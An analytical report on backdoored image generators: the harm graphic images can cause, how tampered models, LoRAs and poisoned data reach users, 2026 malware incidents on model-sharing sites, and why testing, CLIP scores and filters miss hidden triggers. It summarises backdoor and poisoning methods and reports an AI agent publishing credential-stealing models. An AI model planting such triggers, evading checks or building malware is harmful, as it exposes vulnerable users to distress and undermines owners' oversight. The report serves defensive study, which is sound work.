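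Robert, Stene and colleagues (2021), in *Media Exposure and Post-traumatic Stress Symptoms*, replicated the link between media exposure and post-traumatic stress symptoms in 1,760 people in France, about seven months after the Paris attacks of November 2015. Holman and colleagues also cite a study of London schoolchildren who saw the attacks of 11 September 2001 only on television and reported intrusive images and poorer functioning six months later.

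Yamin, Lev-Ari and colleagues (2025), in *Social media impact and smartwatch monitoring*, surveyed 2,536 Jewish adults in Israel after the attacks of 7 October 2023. They analysed those who had not been physically harmed or evacuated, and whose immediate families had not been killed, injured or abducted. Each further step on their scale of exposure to gory videos was associated with about 26% higher odds of screening positive for PTSD (odds ratio 1.259). Between 15.9% and 24.7% still screened positive after seven months, depending on how strictly the researchers defined the condition. These figures come from a questionnaire, and a diagnosis would require an interview with a clinician.

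None of these surveys can prove that the images caused the symptoms. Frightened people may look at more coverage, and Holman and colleagues describe a cycle in which distress after one event predicts heavier viewing after the next. They try to account for this by adjusting for earlier mental health problems, and they report that the link also holds among people who had none. This makes it more likely that the images have a real effect, but some other difference between heavy and light viewers could still explain part of the link.

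Even if the images do cause lasting symptoms, the people surveyed had much heavier exposure than a backdoor would produce. They watched for hours a day over several days, and the violence was real, recent and in some cases a threat to them. Someone who sees a disturbing picture in an image generator can close the window. The surveys support the idea that large amounts of graphic material can do lasting harm, but they provide very little evidence about the effects of a few artificial pictures.

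### Pictures of self-harm

A harmful picture might affect what people at risk of self-harm do, as well as distress them. Marchant, Hawton and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Web-Based Sharing and Viewing of Self-Harm–Related Videos and Photographs*, reviewed 19 studies of young people. They found reports that such images made self-harm seem normal or made it worse, but also reports of support, solidarity and relief. Most of the studies were wholly or partly qualitative, and they differed too much for the reviewers to combine them into one estimate of the effect.

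For *The influence of online images on self-harm* (2017), Jacob, Evans and Scourfield interviewed 21 people aged 16 to 24 in Wales who had a history of self-harm. The interviewees described physical reactions to the images and said the images inspired them to act. They said they looked for self-harm material online mainly for the pictures, more than for conversation. Qualitative interviews like these can show how a picture affects a person but not how common the effect is.

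*Experiences of Social Media Platforms’ Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content* reports a survey of more than 5,000 people. It found that 82.9% had seen self-harm content without searching for it, and about 86% were 14 or younger when they first saw any. Roughly a third said such content worsened their mood, and 1.5% said it improved their mood. Among respondents with a history of self-harm, about three quarters said they had harmed themselves more severely because of what they saw.

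That last figure can't be applied to young people in general, because nearly all of the respondents had a history of self-harm and they were judging for themselves what had caused their behaviour. Marchant and colleagues describe a Canadian study with firmer evidence, which compared hospital records from before and after the death of a teenager whose video about her experiences had drawn wide publicity. The monthly rate of emergency visits for suicidal thoughts and self-harm among 11- to 17-year-olds did not change significantly after her death was announced. However, that video and its publicity differ from graphic pictures, and a hospital study would miss people who never sought treatment.

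More than half of the survey's respondents also said that the effect of self-harm content depended on their emotions at the time. If emotional words in a prompt sometimes reflect the user's mood, a backdoor like the one Wei and colleagues built could show people a disturbing picture when they are least able to cope with it. Nobody has measured how often the words in image prompts match the user's mood, and this is probably the most important gap in the evidence about emotional triggers.

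### Surprise, personal relevance and artificial pictures

A user who triggers a backdoor has no warning, unlike the participants in a film study. Research on trigger warnings, the notices that some teachers place before upsetting material, gives only limited support for the idea that surprise would make the experience worse. *Students' Beliefs About Trigger Warnings* (Sevincer, Tenbrueggen and Sokolis, 2024) cites a combined analysis of earlier studies in which warnings had no effect on people's emotional reaction to the material, although they made people more uneasy beforehand.

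If a warning does not soften the reaction, the lack of one may not add much to it. But participants in these experiments still know that they are in a study and that something unpleasant may follow, while a person who asks for a picture of a dog does not expect this. That person may also feel that their own words produced the result, or that the system responded to them personally. The experiments on warnings do not test how these differences affect the reaction.

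Whether an image seems relevant to the viewer's own life probably matters, though perhaps not in the way Wei and colleagues assume. Five days after the 2016 mass shooting on Latin Night at Pulse, a gay nightclub in Orlando, Holman and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of Americans. Respondents who were LGBTQ+ or Hispanic reported more acute stress, and those who were both reported more still. This was partly because these groups had followed more of the coverage. Young people interviewed for *#BeSeen* worried that a self-harm image could bring back memories for someone trying to recover from a trauma.

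Kimble and colleagues found that students who had experienced an assault were not more distressed by passages about assault than other students were. The students' level of PTSD symptoms did predict distress. If the same holds for pictures, a person's current PTSD symptoms are a better guide to their reaction than the subject of their earlier trauma, and an attacker would gain less from tailoring pictures to a group than the eleven categories imply.

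Users of an image generator also know that the picture does not show a real event. Holman and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers showed participants gory photographs and presented them as either real or Hollywood fakes. Participants rated the supposed fakes as less negative overall, but this was mainly true of men. Women rated both kinds as equally negative. Holman and colleagues point out that these ratings don't measure the viewer's distress. Still, the experiment gives some reason to think that generated images affect viewers less than studies of real violence suggest, though not that they are harmless.

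Together with the film studies, this suggests that a backdoor that produces violent pictures could realistically cause brief distress, possibly with unwanted memories over the next few days. People who already have symptoms of PTSD are likely to react more strongly. Lasting injury from a few generated pictures is possible but unproven, and the case for taking it seriously is strongest for people with a history of self-harm.

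### Flashing images and epilepsy

Someone has already used an image to injure a member of a vulnerable group. Flashing light can set off seizures in a minority of people with epilepsy. In December 2016 somebody sent a flashing animation on Twitter to Kurt Eichenwald, an American journalist who had written publicly about his epilepsy, with a message saying that he deserved a seizure, and he had one. A Texas grand jury indicted a man for aggravated assault with a deadly weapon, counting the animation as part of the weapon. Eichenwald also sued, and in *Eichenwald v. Rivello* (2018) a federal court in Maryland allowed his battery claim to proceed, although battery normally requires physical contact.

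Later attackers targeted whole audiences. In November 2019, Twitter users posted flashing images using the name and hashtags of the Epilepsy Foundation, an American charity. They did not need to identify individual victims, because many of the charity's followers had epilepsy. Supplying a tampered generator to a support group would be similar in this respect.

In the epilepsy cases, a flashing image acts directly on the brain, and the seizure is a visible medical event that closely follows the image. The distress an emotional backdoor is meant to cause varies much more between people, and a doctor or a court would find it harder to trace a worsening of depression to one picture. The sender of a flashing image also chooses the recipient or audience and often makes the intention plain, while someone who tampers with a model may never learn who used the trigger.

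In the United Kingdom, a campaign named after Zach Eagling, a boy with epilepsy, led to section 183 of the Online Safety Act 2023. Under that law, a person who electronically sends flashing images intending to harm someone with epilepsy can go to prison for up to five years. Prosecutors don't have to show that the victim had a seizure, because the Act also counts alarm and distress as harm. But the offence applies only to flashing images, so it would not cover a violent still picture that somebody had arranged for a person with PTSD to see.

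## How a tampered model reaches users

Someone who tampers with an image generator has to get other people to use it. *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models* (Naseh, Roh and colleagues, 2024) describes four ways to do this. The attacker can release a tampered model on a public site, leave tampered pictures online for a developer to collect, work as an insider, or be the company that runs the service. An attacker could also publish a small add-on file or take on fine-tuning work for a service owner.

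| Route | What the attacker needs | Who could notice | Whom it could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete model on a sharing site | An account and a public model to alter | People who download it, and the site | Everyone who downloads it, and the customers of any service that adopts it |
| Add-on file | An account and an ordinary graphics computer | People who download it, and the site | Hundreds of thousands of downloads for a popular file, plus any remixes |
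| Outsourced fine-tuning | A contract with a service owner | The owner, who still has the original model | Every user of that service |
| Poisoned training data | A place to put pictures that a developer will collect | Whoever selects the training data | Everyone who uses the model or its descendants |
| Insider, or the provider itself | Permission to change the data or the model | Colleagues, if they review changes | Every user of the provider's service |

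### Complete models

An attacker can alter a public model and publish the tampered version. Pin-Yu Chen of IBM, who helped develop a 2023 attack called BadDiffusion, told VentureBeat that a single graphics processor can be enough to make the changes. BadDiffusion targeted generators that take no text prompt, but the attacks on Stable Diffusion's encoder and denoiser also started from a public model.

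A download often includes program code as well as the model's numbers. Briglia and colleagues explain that their code-based backdoor could spread through Hugging Face, a large site for sharing AI models, or inside a software package advertised as a faster version of a known model. To load such a model from Hugging Face, the user has to switch on a setting that lets the publisher's code run. Legitimate models from Microsoft and Salesforce need the same setting, so a request to switch it on is only weak evidence of tampering.

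Reading the code may not help either. Briglia and colleagues gave 14 machine-learning practitioners clean and tampered code files for two models that interpret pictures. Nobody raised a security concern at first, and most preferred the tampered version of each. After the researchers warned them that there might be a backdoor, one of the 14 found one of the two backdoors. The group was small and had only 20 minutes, but in practice a reviewer would also have to work out which files to read.

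In July 2026, the security firm Zafran described flaws in Diffusers, a software library for running image generators, that let a model's files run code even when users had refused to allow custom code. People download the library seven to eight million times a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* and The Hacker News' *Hugging Face Diffusers Flaws Could Let Model Repositories Execute Arbitrary Code* (2026). Hugging Face had released a corrected version in May. An attacker who can run code on a computer could in principle replace part of the image generator, though stealing passwords is a more obvious use of that access.

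### Add-on files

Many people who use open image generators leave the main model alone and add a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a small file that teaches it a character or style. If *W* is one of the model's tables of numbers, the LoRA supplies two much thinner tables, *A* and *B*, and the program replaces *W* with

*W* + α × *B* × *A*,

where α sets the strength of the effect. The product of the two thin tables has the same dimensions as *W*, so a file of 2 to 200 megabytes can change the behaviour of a far larger model.

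*Customization under Fire* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 868,069 LoRAs trained in one month on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. The most popular files there have hundreds of thousands of downloads or more. Users choose files by their preview pictures, descriptions and ratings. The sites also examine the previews and may look for copies of existing files, but they have no tools to find hidden behaviour in a file's weights.

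The researchers tested this by uploading tampered LoRAs to Civitai and a similar site, Liblib. Neither site detected them, and the triggers worked almost every time. The researchers have since reported the problem to the sites. One of their two attacks produces propaganda in response to general words, while the other produces sexual or otherwise harmful pictures only in response to a secret key that the attacker holds. The second attack would let an attacker misuse somebody else's generator, but an ordinary user probably wouldn't trigger it by accident.

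In *When LoRA Betrays*, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) came closer to an attack that could distress an ordinary user. They built LoRAs for Stable Diffusion 1.5 that drew in a normal artistic style unless the prompt included a common phrase about picture quality. With that phrase, the model produced violence, gore or other disturbing content in 75 to 88% of cases, depending on the style and the type of content. The prompts were short and followed a fixed pattern, and an AI model judged the results. The researchers also tested Stable Diffusion XL, but only with harmless swaps such as a cat for a car, which worked 99.6% of the time.

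Such an attack takes some skill. When Lyu and colleagues simply trained a LoRA on tampered examples, the swap worked only about 5% of the time, because the small file could not distinguish "car" from "cool car".

A backdoor can also spread without the attacker's help, because users merge several LoRAs and upload the result under their own names. In tests by Chen, Li and colleagues, the trigger still worked nearly every time after more than five rounds of remixing. When Lyu and colleagues combined four of their style LoRAs, the success rate fell from 81.4% to 65.5%, and ordinary pictures matched their prompts less well. The studies used different attacks and ways of combining files, so how well a backdoor survives probably depends on the design. Someone who downloads a remix may never learn that it includes the tampered file.

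### Contractors, training data and insiders

A contractor who fine-tunes a model for a service owner controls the whole training process, as Wu and colleagues assumed their attacker did. The contractor reaches only that owner's users but does not have to compete for downloads. The owner can investigate more easily than someone who finds a model online, because the owner knows who did the work and can ask for the training pictures or pay another firm to repeat the job.

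An attacker with no access to the developer can post tampered pictures with captions on the web and hope that the developer collects them. Developers often discard pictures that don't match their captions, but a tampered picture can still match its caption. In one experiment by Naseh and colleagues, tampered examples made up only 0.2% of a collection of 200,000. The model still learned the backdoor well enough to produce the target content far more often than a clean model did.

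In that experiment, an existing model was trained further. Developers train base models on far larger collections, and an attacker can't be sure that the developers will include any particular picture. Chen, Li and colleagues consider it impractical for an attack to rely on manipulating huge public datasets. But if such an attack succeeded, every copy of the model would contain the backdoor from the day of release.

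An insider at a provider doesn't need this luck, because they can already change the data or the model. An outsider who breaks in may gain similar powers. During a security evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems through the part that processes datasets. The intrusion shows that sharing sites are vulnerable, but not that anyone altered a model there. Afterwards, a strategist at the security firm Sysdig advised companies to back up their models as carefully as their databases. A backup would also give them a clean copy for comparison.

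### What the 10 to 15 dollars pays for

*Backdooring Bias (B^2) into Stable Diffusion Models* (2025), the published version of the study by Naseh and colleagues, puts the cost of an attack at 10 to 15 dollars. The 2024 version traces such a figure to the price of a few hundred pictures from Midjourney, a commercial image generator, at two to three cents each. Paying GPT-4 to write the prompts brought the total to between $12.80 and $17.80.

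The cost estimate leaves out the computing needed to fine-tune the model, the attacker's time, and the work of getting people to use the altered model. It is for a backdoor that biases pictures, for example by giving Einstein a top hat when the prompt mentions that he is writing. On varied prompts containing the trigger words, the biased feature appeared in 47 to 81% of pictures from the altered versions of Stable Diffusion 2 and Stable Diffusion XL, compared with 7 to 44% from the clean models. A commercial generator might refuse to supply violent pictures, so an attacker who wanted those could face different costs. Still, the estimate suggests that the price of training examples is unlikely to deter anyone.

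### Downloaded models and hosted services

A person who downloads an open model can inspect its files, compare it with an earlier version and keep using a copy that works. But nobody can recall copies that others have made. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that when Hugging Face disabled several malicious language models in November 2026, a copy of one remained available on another site, Ollama.

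Users of a hosted service see only the pictures and have to trust the owner. An outsider can't upload a replacement model, so an attacker needs an insider, a break-in or an owner who unknowingly installs a tampered file. The owner can remove a bad model for everybody at once, and only the owner can compare complaints from different users and see that their prompts had a word in common. Many small services run open models that they downloaded, so a tampered download can reach their customers, who can't check the files themselves and depend on the owner's care.

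### Incidents up to late 2026

Attackers repeatedly used Hugging Face to spread malicious code in 2026. In March, *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) reported a fake language model that gave an attacker remote control of any computer that loaded it. The model had been online for three days and downloaded 108 times, and the site's scanners had either found nothing or not finished checking it.

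In May, a page imitating OpenAI's Privacy Filter model reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list. It installed a program that stole data from browsers and cryptocurrency wallets. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) puts the number of downloads at more than 200,000, and The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) puts it at about 244,000 within 18 hours. The attackers may have inflated these numbers to make the page look trustworthy. The same month, Ali (2026), in *Malicious ML Model Report*, described files labelled as LoRA weights that searched the user's computer and contacted outside servers. Hugging Face had marked them as unsafe, but people could still download them.

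More cases followed in the autumn. A Russian news report by Antipov (2026), *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму*, describes imitations of the Qwen2 language model that mined cryptocurrency for the attacker. One popular imitation contained no neural network. In November, an AI agent published fake models that stole passwords and keys. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that Hugging Face disabled all 13 pages the same day and that investigators found no real victim. Two days later, a researcher scanned all 3.27 million public models on the site and found five malicious ones, with 2,428 downloads in total.

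These attackers mainly wanted their code to run when somebody opened the file, and some didn't include a working model. The cases show that people will download and run files from strangers, which an attacker would also need them to do to spread a backdoored generator. The uploads to Civitai and Liblib were research demonstrations. Briglia and colleagues also demonstrated distribution, but they kept the tampered model they used in a private repository.

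None of the attacks on users in these reports involved an image generator with a hidden trigger, and there appears to be no confirmed public case of one harming anyone. How much we can infer from this absence depends on how likely people would be to recognise such an attack. If *n* attacks had taken place, each with a probability *d* of becoming publicly known, the chance of hearing about none of them would be (1 − *d*)ⁿ. If *d* were 5%, a figure invented for illustration, ten attacks would all stay unknown about 60% of the time, but sixty would do so less than 5% of the time.

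The true value of *d* may well be low. Malicious code contacts servers and leaves files that investigators can trace, whereas a backdoor may leave only one strange picture. The lack of known cases is therefore some evidence against widespread attacks, but little evidence against a handful of them. It may also partly reflect a lack of motive, since attackers can make money from stolen passwords but usually not from upsetting a stranger.

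### What checks of origin can prove

A file hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and changing even one number in a model produces a different hash. Users can check that they have the publisher's file by comparing its hash with the one the publisher announced. This check fails if the attacker controls the page and can replace both the file and the hash. A digital signature is stronger because the publisher creates it with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that the holder of the secret key approved this exact file. A user who insisted on OpenAI's signature would have rejected the imitation of Privacy Filter, provided that OpenAI signed the real one.

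A valid signature doesn't show that a model behaves well. If a contractor, an insider or a poisoned dataset introduced a backdoor before the publisher signed the model, the signature covers the tampered version. An attacker can also sign their own model, and the signature will correctly show that it came from them. When someone merges LoRAs, the result is a new file that the original signatures don't cover.

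Training records list the original model, the data, the code and the people who did the work, so an owner who finds a backdoor can trace when it entered and which other models share the same source. But the records depend on the honesty of whoever kept them. Hashes of the training pictures can prove that nobody changed the collection after the developer listed it, but a picture that was tampered with before then will still pass the check.

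Sharing sites mostly scan for malicious code. One defence against such code is a file format such as safetensors, which stores only numbers and cannot run a program when loaded. This would have stopped several of the attacks of 2026, but a learned backdoor is itself made of numbers, so a safe file can hold it as easily as it holds an untampered model. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* says that conventional detection methods also miss learned backdoors. Finding one requires testing the model itself.

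### Who is responsible

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned two relevant practices since February 2025. One is using subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair people's ability to make informed decisions. The other is exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour, or is meant to, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

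A generator that pushed vulnerable teenagers towards self-harm could meet this test. One that left a veteran with unwanted memories for a week might not, because the law requires a change in behaviour as well as harm. Long-term depression or PTSD could count as a disability, but being sad when typing a prompt would not.

The bans apply to anyone who places an AI *system* on the market, puts it into service or uses it. According to the Act's preamble, a model becomes part of a system only when somebody adds components such as a user interface. An attacker who uploads only a model or a LoRA might therefore fall outside Article 5, although other criminal laws could apply. A service owner who builds a website around the model is covered, even without intending the harm, because the effect is enough. The preamble makes some allowance for unforeseeable factors outside the system, but a backdoor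 is inside it, and it is unclear how a regulator would treat an owner whom the attacker had deceived.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act mentions data poisoning directly and requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to tampering with training data or pre-trained components. This duty covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring or medical devices. A general image generator for the public would not normally be one.

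The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance. Its 2025 report on adversarial machine learning treats poisoned data and models as supply-chain risks and recommends, among other steps, verifying downloaded data with hashes and scanning model files for vulnerabilities. In a 2024 guide to developing generative AI software, NIST recommends that developers confirm the integrity of training and fine-tuning data before using it and record where each component came from. NIST cannot enforce these steps, but a service owner can make them binding on a fine-tuning company by writing them into the contract.

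## Why ordinary testing and image filters miss the tampering

A model from a known source can still have a backdoor, so a service owner also has to examine the pictures it produces. Most owners would try a range of prompts and install a filter that blocks harmful pictures. Both methods work against some backdoors, and a short calculation shows which ones a test is likely to miss.

### How many prompts a random test needs

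Suppose that a share *f* of the test prompts contains the trigger, and that the tester recognises each triggered picture as a problem with probability *d*. A single prompt then exposes the backdoor with probability *f* × *d*. If the prompts are independent of each other, the chance that *n* of them all fail to expose it is (1 − *fd*)ⁿ. A tester who wants a 95% chance of at least one finding has to bring this down to 5%, which requires

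*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *fd*) ≈ 3 / (*fd*).

The shares in this table are invented, but they cover the kinds of trigger that researchers have studied.

| Trigger | Share of prompts that contain it | Chance that the tester recognises the picture | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common emotional word | 1% | 100% | 299 |
| Common emotional word, less obvious picture | 1% | 50% | 598 |
| Unusual word | 1 in 10,000 | 100% | about 30,000 |
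| Rare phrase | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100% | about 3 million |
| Invisible character that testers never type | 0 | any | no number is enough |

One person could look through 299 pictures in an afternoon. At ten seconds each, three million pictures would take more than 8,000 hours.

The value of *d* is easy to overestimate. Some backdoors work on only three quarters of the prompts that contain the trigger, and a tester who sees a wounded dog after typing "sad dog" may attribute it to the model's interpretation of the prompt. Often nobody looks at the pictures. When an owner generates thousands of them to calculate an FID, a few violent ones barely affect the score, so the test may trigger the backdoor several times without anyone finding out.

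The value of *f* depends on where the test prompts come from. Researchers usually take theirs from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs with plain descriptive captions. Users probably mention feelings more often than these captions do, so an emotional trigger that is rare in the test could be common in actual use. A tester who suspected an emotional trigger could add emotional words to the test prompts. If half of the prompts contained the right kind of word, five would be enough, but the tester would have to guess which kind.

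By the same formula, a tester who finds nothing in *n* prompts can be 95% confident that *fd* is below about 3/*n*. For 3,000 prompts, this means that fewer than one prompt in 1,000 leads to a picture the tester would recognise as harmful. A service that handles a million prompts a day could still show its users up to 1,000 such pictures daily.

### Side effects in the hateful meme study

Testers can sometimes find a backdoor without typing its trigger, because a poorly made backdoor also affects other prompts. The fullest study of this effect, by Wu and colleagues, appeared in its final version at USENIX Security in August 2025. Most of its experiments used Stable Diffusion 2.

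Wu and colleagues chose four hateful memes, pictures that people share online to spread contempt for a group. One was Pepe the Frog, a cartoon character with a contested meaning. They fine-tuned the model to produce pictures resembling one of the memes when given the prompt "a photo of a cat" or "a photo of a dog". They avoided prompts that the group a meme insults would be especially likely to type, so that nobody could reuse the results as a ready-made attack.

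To measure success, they generated 100 pictures for each prompt and compared them with the meme, using embeddings from BLIP, an image-and-text model. The average similarity reached 81% for the meme that the model learned best, but this is not a success rate. No people took part in the evaluation, so the results don't show whether a member of the insulted group would recognise the meme or feel hurt by it.

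Stronger attacks were also more visible. With little tampered data, the model drew a mixture of real cats and cats with a few features of the meme, but as the amount increased, the ears and whiskers almost disappeared. In one example, the FID was 40.404 for the clean model, 46.80 at the weakest setting and 160.26 at the strongest. For their main experiments, the researchers chose a setting in between, at which the best-learned meme gave an FID of 91.853.

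They calculated these scores from 2,000 MSCOCO captions, few of which could have matched the poisoned prompt. The FID rose because the meme was leaking into pictures of other things. This was less surprising for dogs than for trucks and aeroplanes, which seem to have nothing in common with cats. To find the reason, Wu and colleagues measured how alike two prompts are from the generator's point of view. They had the clean model draw 100 pictures for each prompt, turned every picture into an embedding, and compared each picture in one set with each picture in the other:

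conceptual similarity = average of cos( picture from prompt 1, picture from prompt 2 ) over all pairs,

where the cosine (cos) is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. "Cat" and "truck" were the least similar pair in the cat experiments, and they still scored 60.49%. In every case the side effects weakened as the similarity fell.

As with the backdoor that turned a puppy into a kitten, the likely cause is that training the denoiser to respond differently to one prompt also changes its response to similar ones, in this case extending as far as prompts about trucks.

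Cats and trucks can score 60% without sharing 60% of their meaning, because any two photographs have a good deal in common, such as natural light and a subject near the centre. All of the compared prompts also began with "a photo of a", so some of the spread may come from this shared wording rather than from the concepts. The experiment does not separate the two. It also compared only four words, although the damage across 2,000 captions confirms that the spread was wide.

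Wu and colleagues then built a variant that reduced the side effects. For the meme with the worst result, the FID fell from 91.853 to 49.375. For the other three, it was between 40.4 and 42.6, close to the clean model's 40.404. Prompts for dogs, trucks and aeroplanes produced normal pictures again, while the prompt for a cat still produced the meme, though the resemblance was slightly weaker. The variant also worked on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, and with nudity in place of a meme. All the prompts contained a single concept, so the study didn't test the longer prompts that people often write.

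A tester can find the basic attack with a handful of prompts, because almost any request for a photograph could reveal it and *f* is close to 1. With the quieter variant, *f* falls to roughly the share of prompts about cats, so the tampering is much harder to find. An FID of 42 would not alarm an owner. Many owners have no score from the clean model to compare it with, and legitimate fine-tuning can also change the FID a little.

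Some traces of the tampering may remain because, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can list in advance every prompt that an attack affects. Their finding about similarity suggests that the effect should grow stronger as prompts get closer to the trigger, so a tester who asks for a dog and gets one with an oddly cartoonish mouth should try related words next.

### Whether CLIP scores expose EmoAttack

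An owner could also use a program to look for pictures that don't fit their prompts. If a request for a dog produces an unrelated violent scene, the picture should have a low CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its text. Wei and colleagues tried this on their own emotional backdoor with 240 prompts, half of which contained the trigger. The scores of the two halves looked similar on a graph, and they concluded that triggered pictures would be hard to identify by their CLIP scores.

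Their detailed results are more mixed. They tested one kind of backdoor that produces pictures unrelated to the prompt and another that produces pictures matching the prompt but with violence added. The table shows one model of each kind, with the triggered scores averaged over sadness, anger and isolation.

| Model | Average text score with the trigger | Average text score without the trigger | Standard deviation |
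|---|---|---|---|
| Set 2, pictures ignore the prompt | 0.196 | 0.246 | about 0.03 to 0.04 |
| Set 6, pictures follow the prompt | 0.254 | 0.259 | about 0.02 to 0.03 |

In Set 2, the gap of 0.05 is only a little larger than the normal variation between pictures, so one low score is weak evidence that a picture was triggered. If the scores follow a bell curve, a cut-off halfway between the two averages would catch about 78% of triggered pictures and wrongly flag about 28% of ordinary ones. If 100 of 10,000 prompts contained the trigger, the cut-off would correctly flag about 78 pictures and wrongly flag about 2,800, so fewer than 3% of the flagged pictures would be triggered ones.

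Averages are much more informative because individual variation largely cancels out. With 30 independent pictures of each kind, the gap in Set 2 would be about five times its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference between two such averages. The 240 prompts that Wei and colleagues used should have been enough to reveal it. In practice an owner might need more, since pictures made from the same sentence tend to have similar scores. Set 2 is also a favourable case, because the gap was only about 0.02 to 0.04 in three other models whose pictures ignored the prompt.

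An owner who doesn't know the trigger can't separate the triggered pictures from the rest. But a service that keeps records could average the scores for each common word in its users' prompts and look for unusually low ones. Some would be false leads, because emotional words may be harder to draw than objects even for a clean model. Running the same prompts on a clean copy would show which words' scores had dropped. Wei and colleagues do not report how a clean model scores on emotional prompts, so it is unclear how much of the gap in Set 2 the backdoor caused.

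The method fails in Set 6. The gap is about 0.005, and an owner would need roughly 300 pictures of each kind for it to reach even twice its standard error. The direction isn't consistent either, since pictures triggered by sad words matched their text better than ordinary pictures did (0.269 versus 0.259). CLIP measures whether a picture contains what the text mentions, and a picture of a wounded, unhappy dog fits the words "a sad dog" very well.

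Wei and colleagues are right about single pictures and about backdoors that follow the prompt, but they overstate the case for backdoors that ignore it. They attribute the similar scores to the parts of their training that keep pictures close to normal ones. Those parts apply to prompts without the trigger, so they can't fully explain how well triggered pictures match their text.

### What image filters catch

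A filter that checks the finished picture can block a backdoor's target content even if nobody knows the trigger. A filter on prompts is little help, because a triggered prompt is usually harmless. If a backdoor produces plainly sexual or bloody pictures, an image filter is the best of the ordinary defences. Unlike a test, it protects users immediately, without anyone having to act on a result.

The model's owner has to make sure a filter is in place. In *When Image Generation Goes Wrong*, Schneider and Hagendorff (2024) tested ten popular Stable Diffusion models with harmful prompts and found no refusals or safety measures. Stable Diffusion does have a safety filter, but it works on the finished pictures and is separate from the generator, so whoever runs the model can switch it off.

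Stable Diffusion's own filter turns each picture into a CLIP embedding and blocks the picture if the embedding is close to any of 17 preset concepts. According to *From Seed to Harvest* (2025), this filter is good at detecting sexual content, while another classifier, Q16, covers a broader range that includes violence and hate. An owner who relied on Stable Diffusion's filter could therefore be well protected against a backdoor that produces nudity but much less protected against one that produces gore.

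Newer filters are considerably better. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared three filters with human judgements of 400 generated pictures. Stable Diffusion's filter agreed with the human labels 59.0% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing on a yes-or-no question. A classifier from the 2023 study *Unsafe Diffusion* agreed 73.5% of the time, and OpenAI's Moderation API agreed 89.2% of the time. These agreement rates do not show how many harmful pictures each filter would let through.

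A filter also turns every user's prompt into a test of the model. If the rare phrase appears in one prompt in a million and the filter catches 90% of the resulting pictures, the owner would have a 95% chance of at least one catch after about 3.3 million prompts. A service that handles a million prompts a day would reach that number in less than four days.

That catch is hard to notice among the false alarms. If the filter also wrongly blocks 1% of harmless pictures, this service would have about 10,000 false alarms a day and one real one. Counting blocked pictures would not reveal the trigger, but an owner who also records the prompts could compare how often different phrases lead to a block. A phrase that led to a blocked picture six times out of seven in a week would stand out against the normal rate of 1%.

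### Violence and other content outside a filter's categories

Developers train or instruct each filter to recognise certain categories of harm, and these categories vary. UnsafeBench, a set of about 10,000 labelled pictures for comparing filters, has 11 categories, including violence, self-harm, "shocking" content and spam. The test set in *SafeVision* (2025) has 15, including alcohol and identity cards. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) describes a Google filter with three: sexual, dangerous and violent content. OpenAI's moderation service covers fewer kinds of harm in pictures than in text, so *Old Tricks, New Models* (2026) tested it on images only for sexual content, violence and self-harm.

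A filter with a "violence" category may still miss a particular violent picture. Each developer decides whether the category covers an old injury, a threatening figure or a ruined house, and a picture can be frightening without showing anything on the developer's list. The ShieldGemma 2 paper relabelled parts of UnsafeBench to match its own policies, and for violence it reported only how often filters wrongly flagged harmless pictures. That rate doesn't show how many violent pictures would get through, which matters more when a generator has a backdoor.

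*FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five specialised safety filters on harmful pictures that fall outside the usual categories. The test used 500 pictures that do harm through their use, such as forged records and diagrams that make a dangerous act easier to follow, and 200 harmless pictures of the same types. The filters recognised between 1.6% and 44% of the harmful pictures. ShieldGemma 2 flagged 5.6% of the harmful pictures and 5.5% of the harmless ones, so its results were almost useless for telling them apart.

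OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5.4 did better, recognising 62.6% when Zhu and colleagues gave it a general safety policy and 90.8% when they gave it a more detailed procedure that checked separate conditions for each type of harm. It made no false alarms on the harmless pictures in either case. Much of the failure therefore came from the instructions rather than from an inability to see what the picture showed. Zhu and colleagues did not test violent backdoors, but their results suggest that an owner has a good chance of filtering an unusual kind of harm if they can describe it precisely, which the owner of a backdoored generator can't do because they don't know what harm to describe.

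In this study, the filter Llama Guard 4 recognised 14.6% of the harmful pictures from the image alone and 43% when it also received the prompt. Those prompts were themselves harmful requests, so they revealed the purpose. A prompt containing a backdoor trigger may be an innocent request for a picture of a dog, which would offer no such clue and could even make the harmful image seem more acceptable.

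### Pictures that harm only some viewers

Hateful memes are the best-studied example of pictures that seem harmless to people who don't know what they mean. Wu and colleagues chose them partly because they are hard for filters to detect. They report that Stable Diffusion's filter classed Pepe the Frog as safe. They also cite a classifier that was over 90% accurate on five broad kinds of unsafe picture but only 44.19% accurate on hateful memes. This classifier appears to be the *Unsafe Diffusion* one that came second in the comparison by Leng and colleagues.

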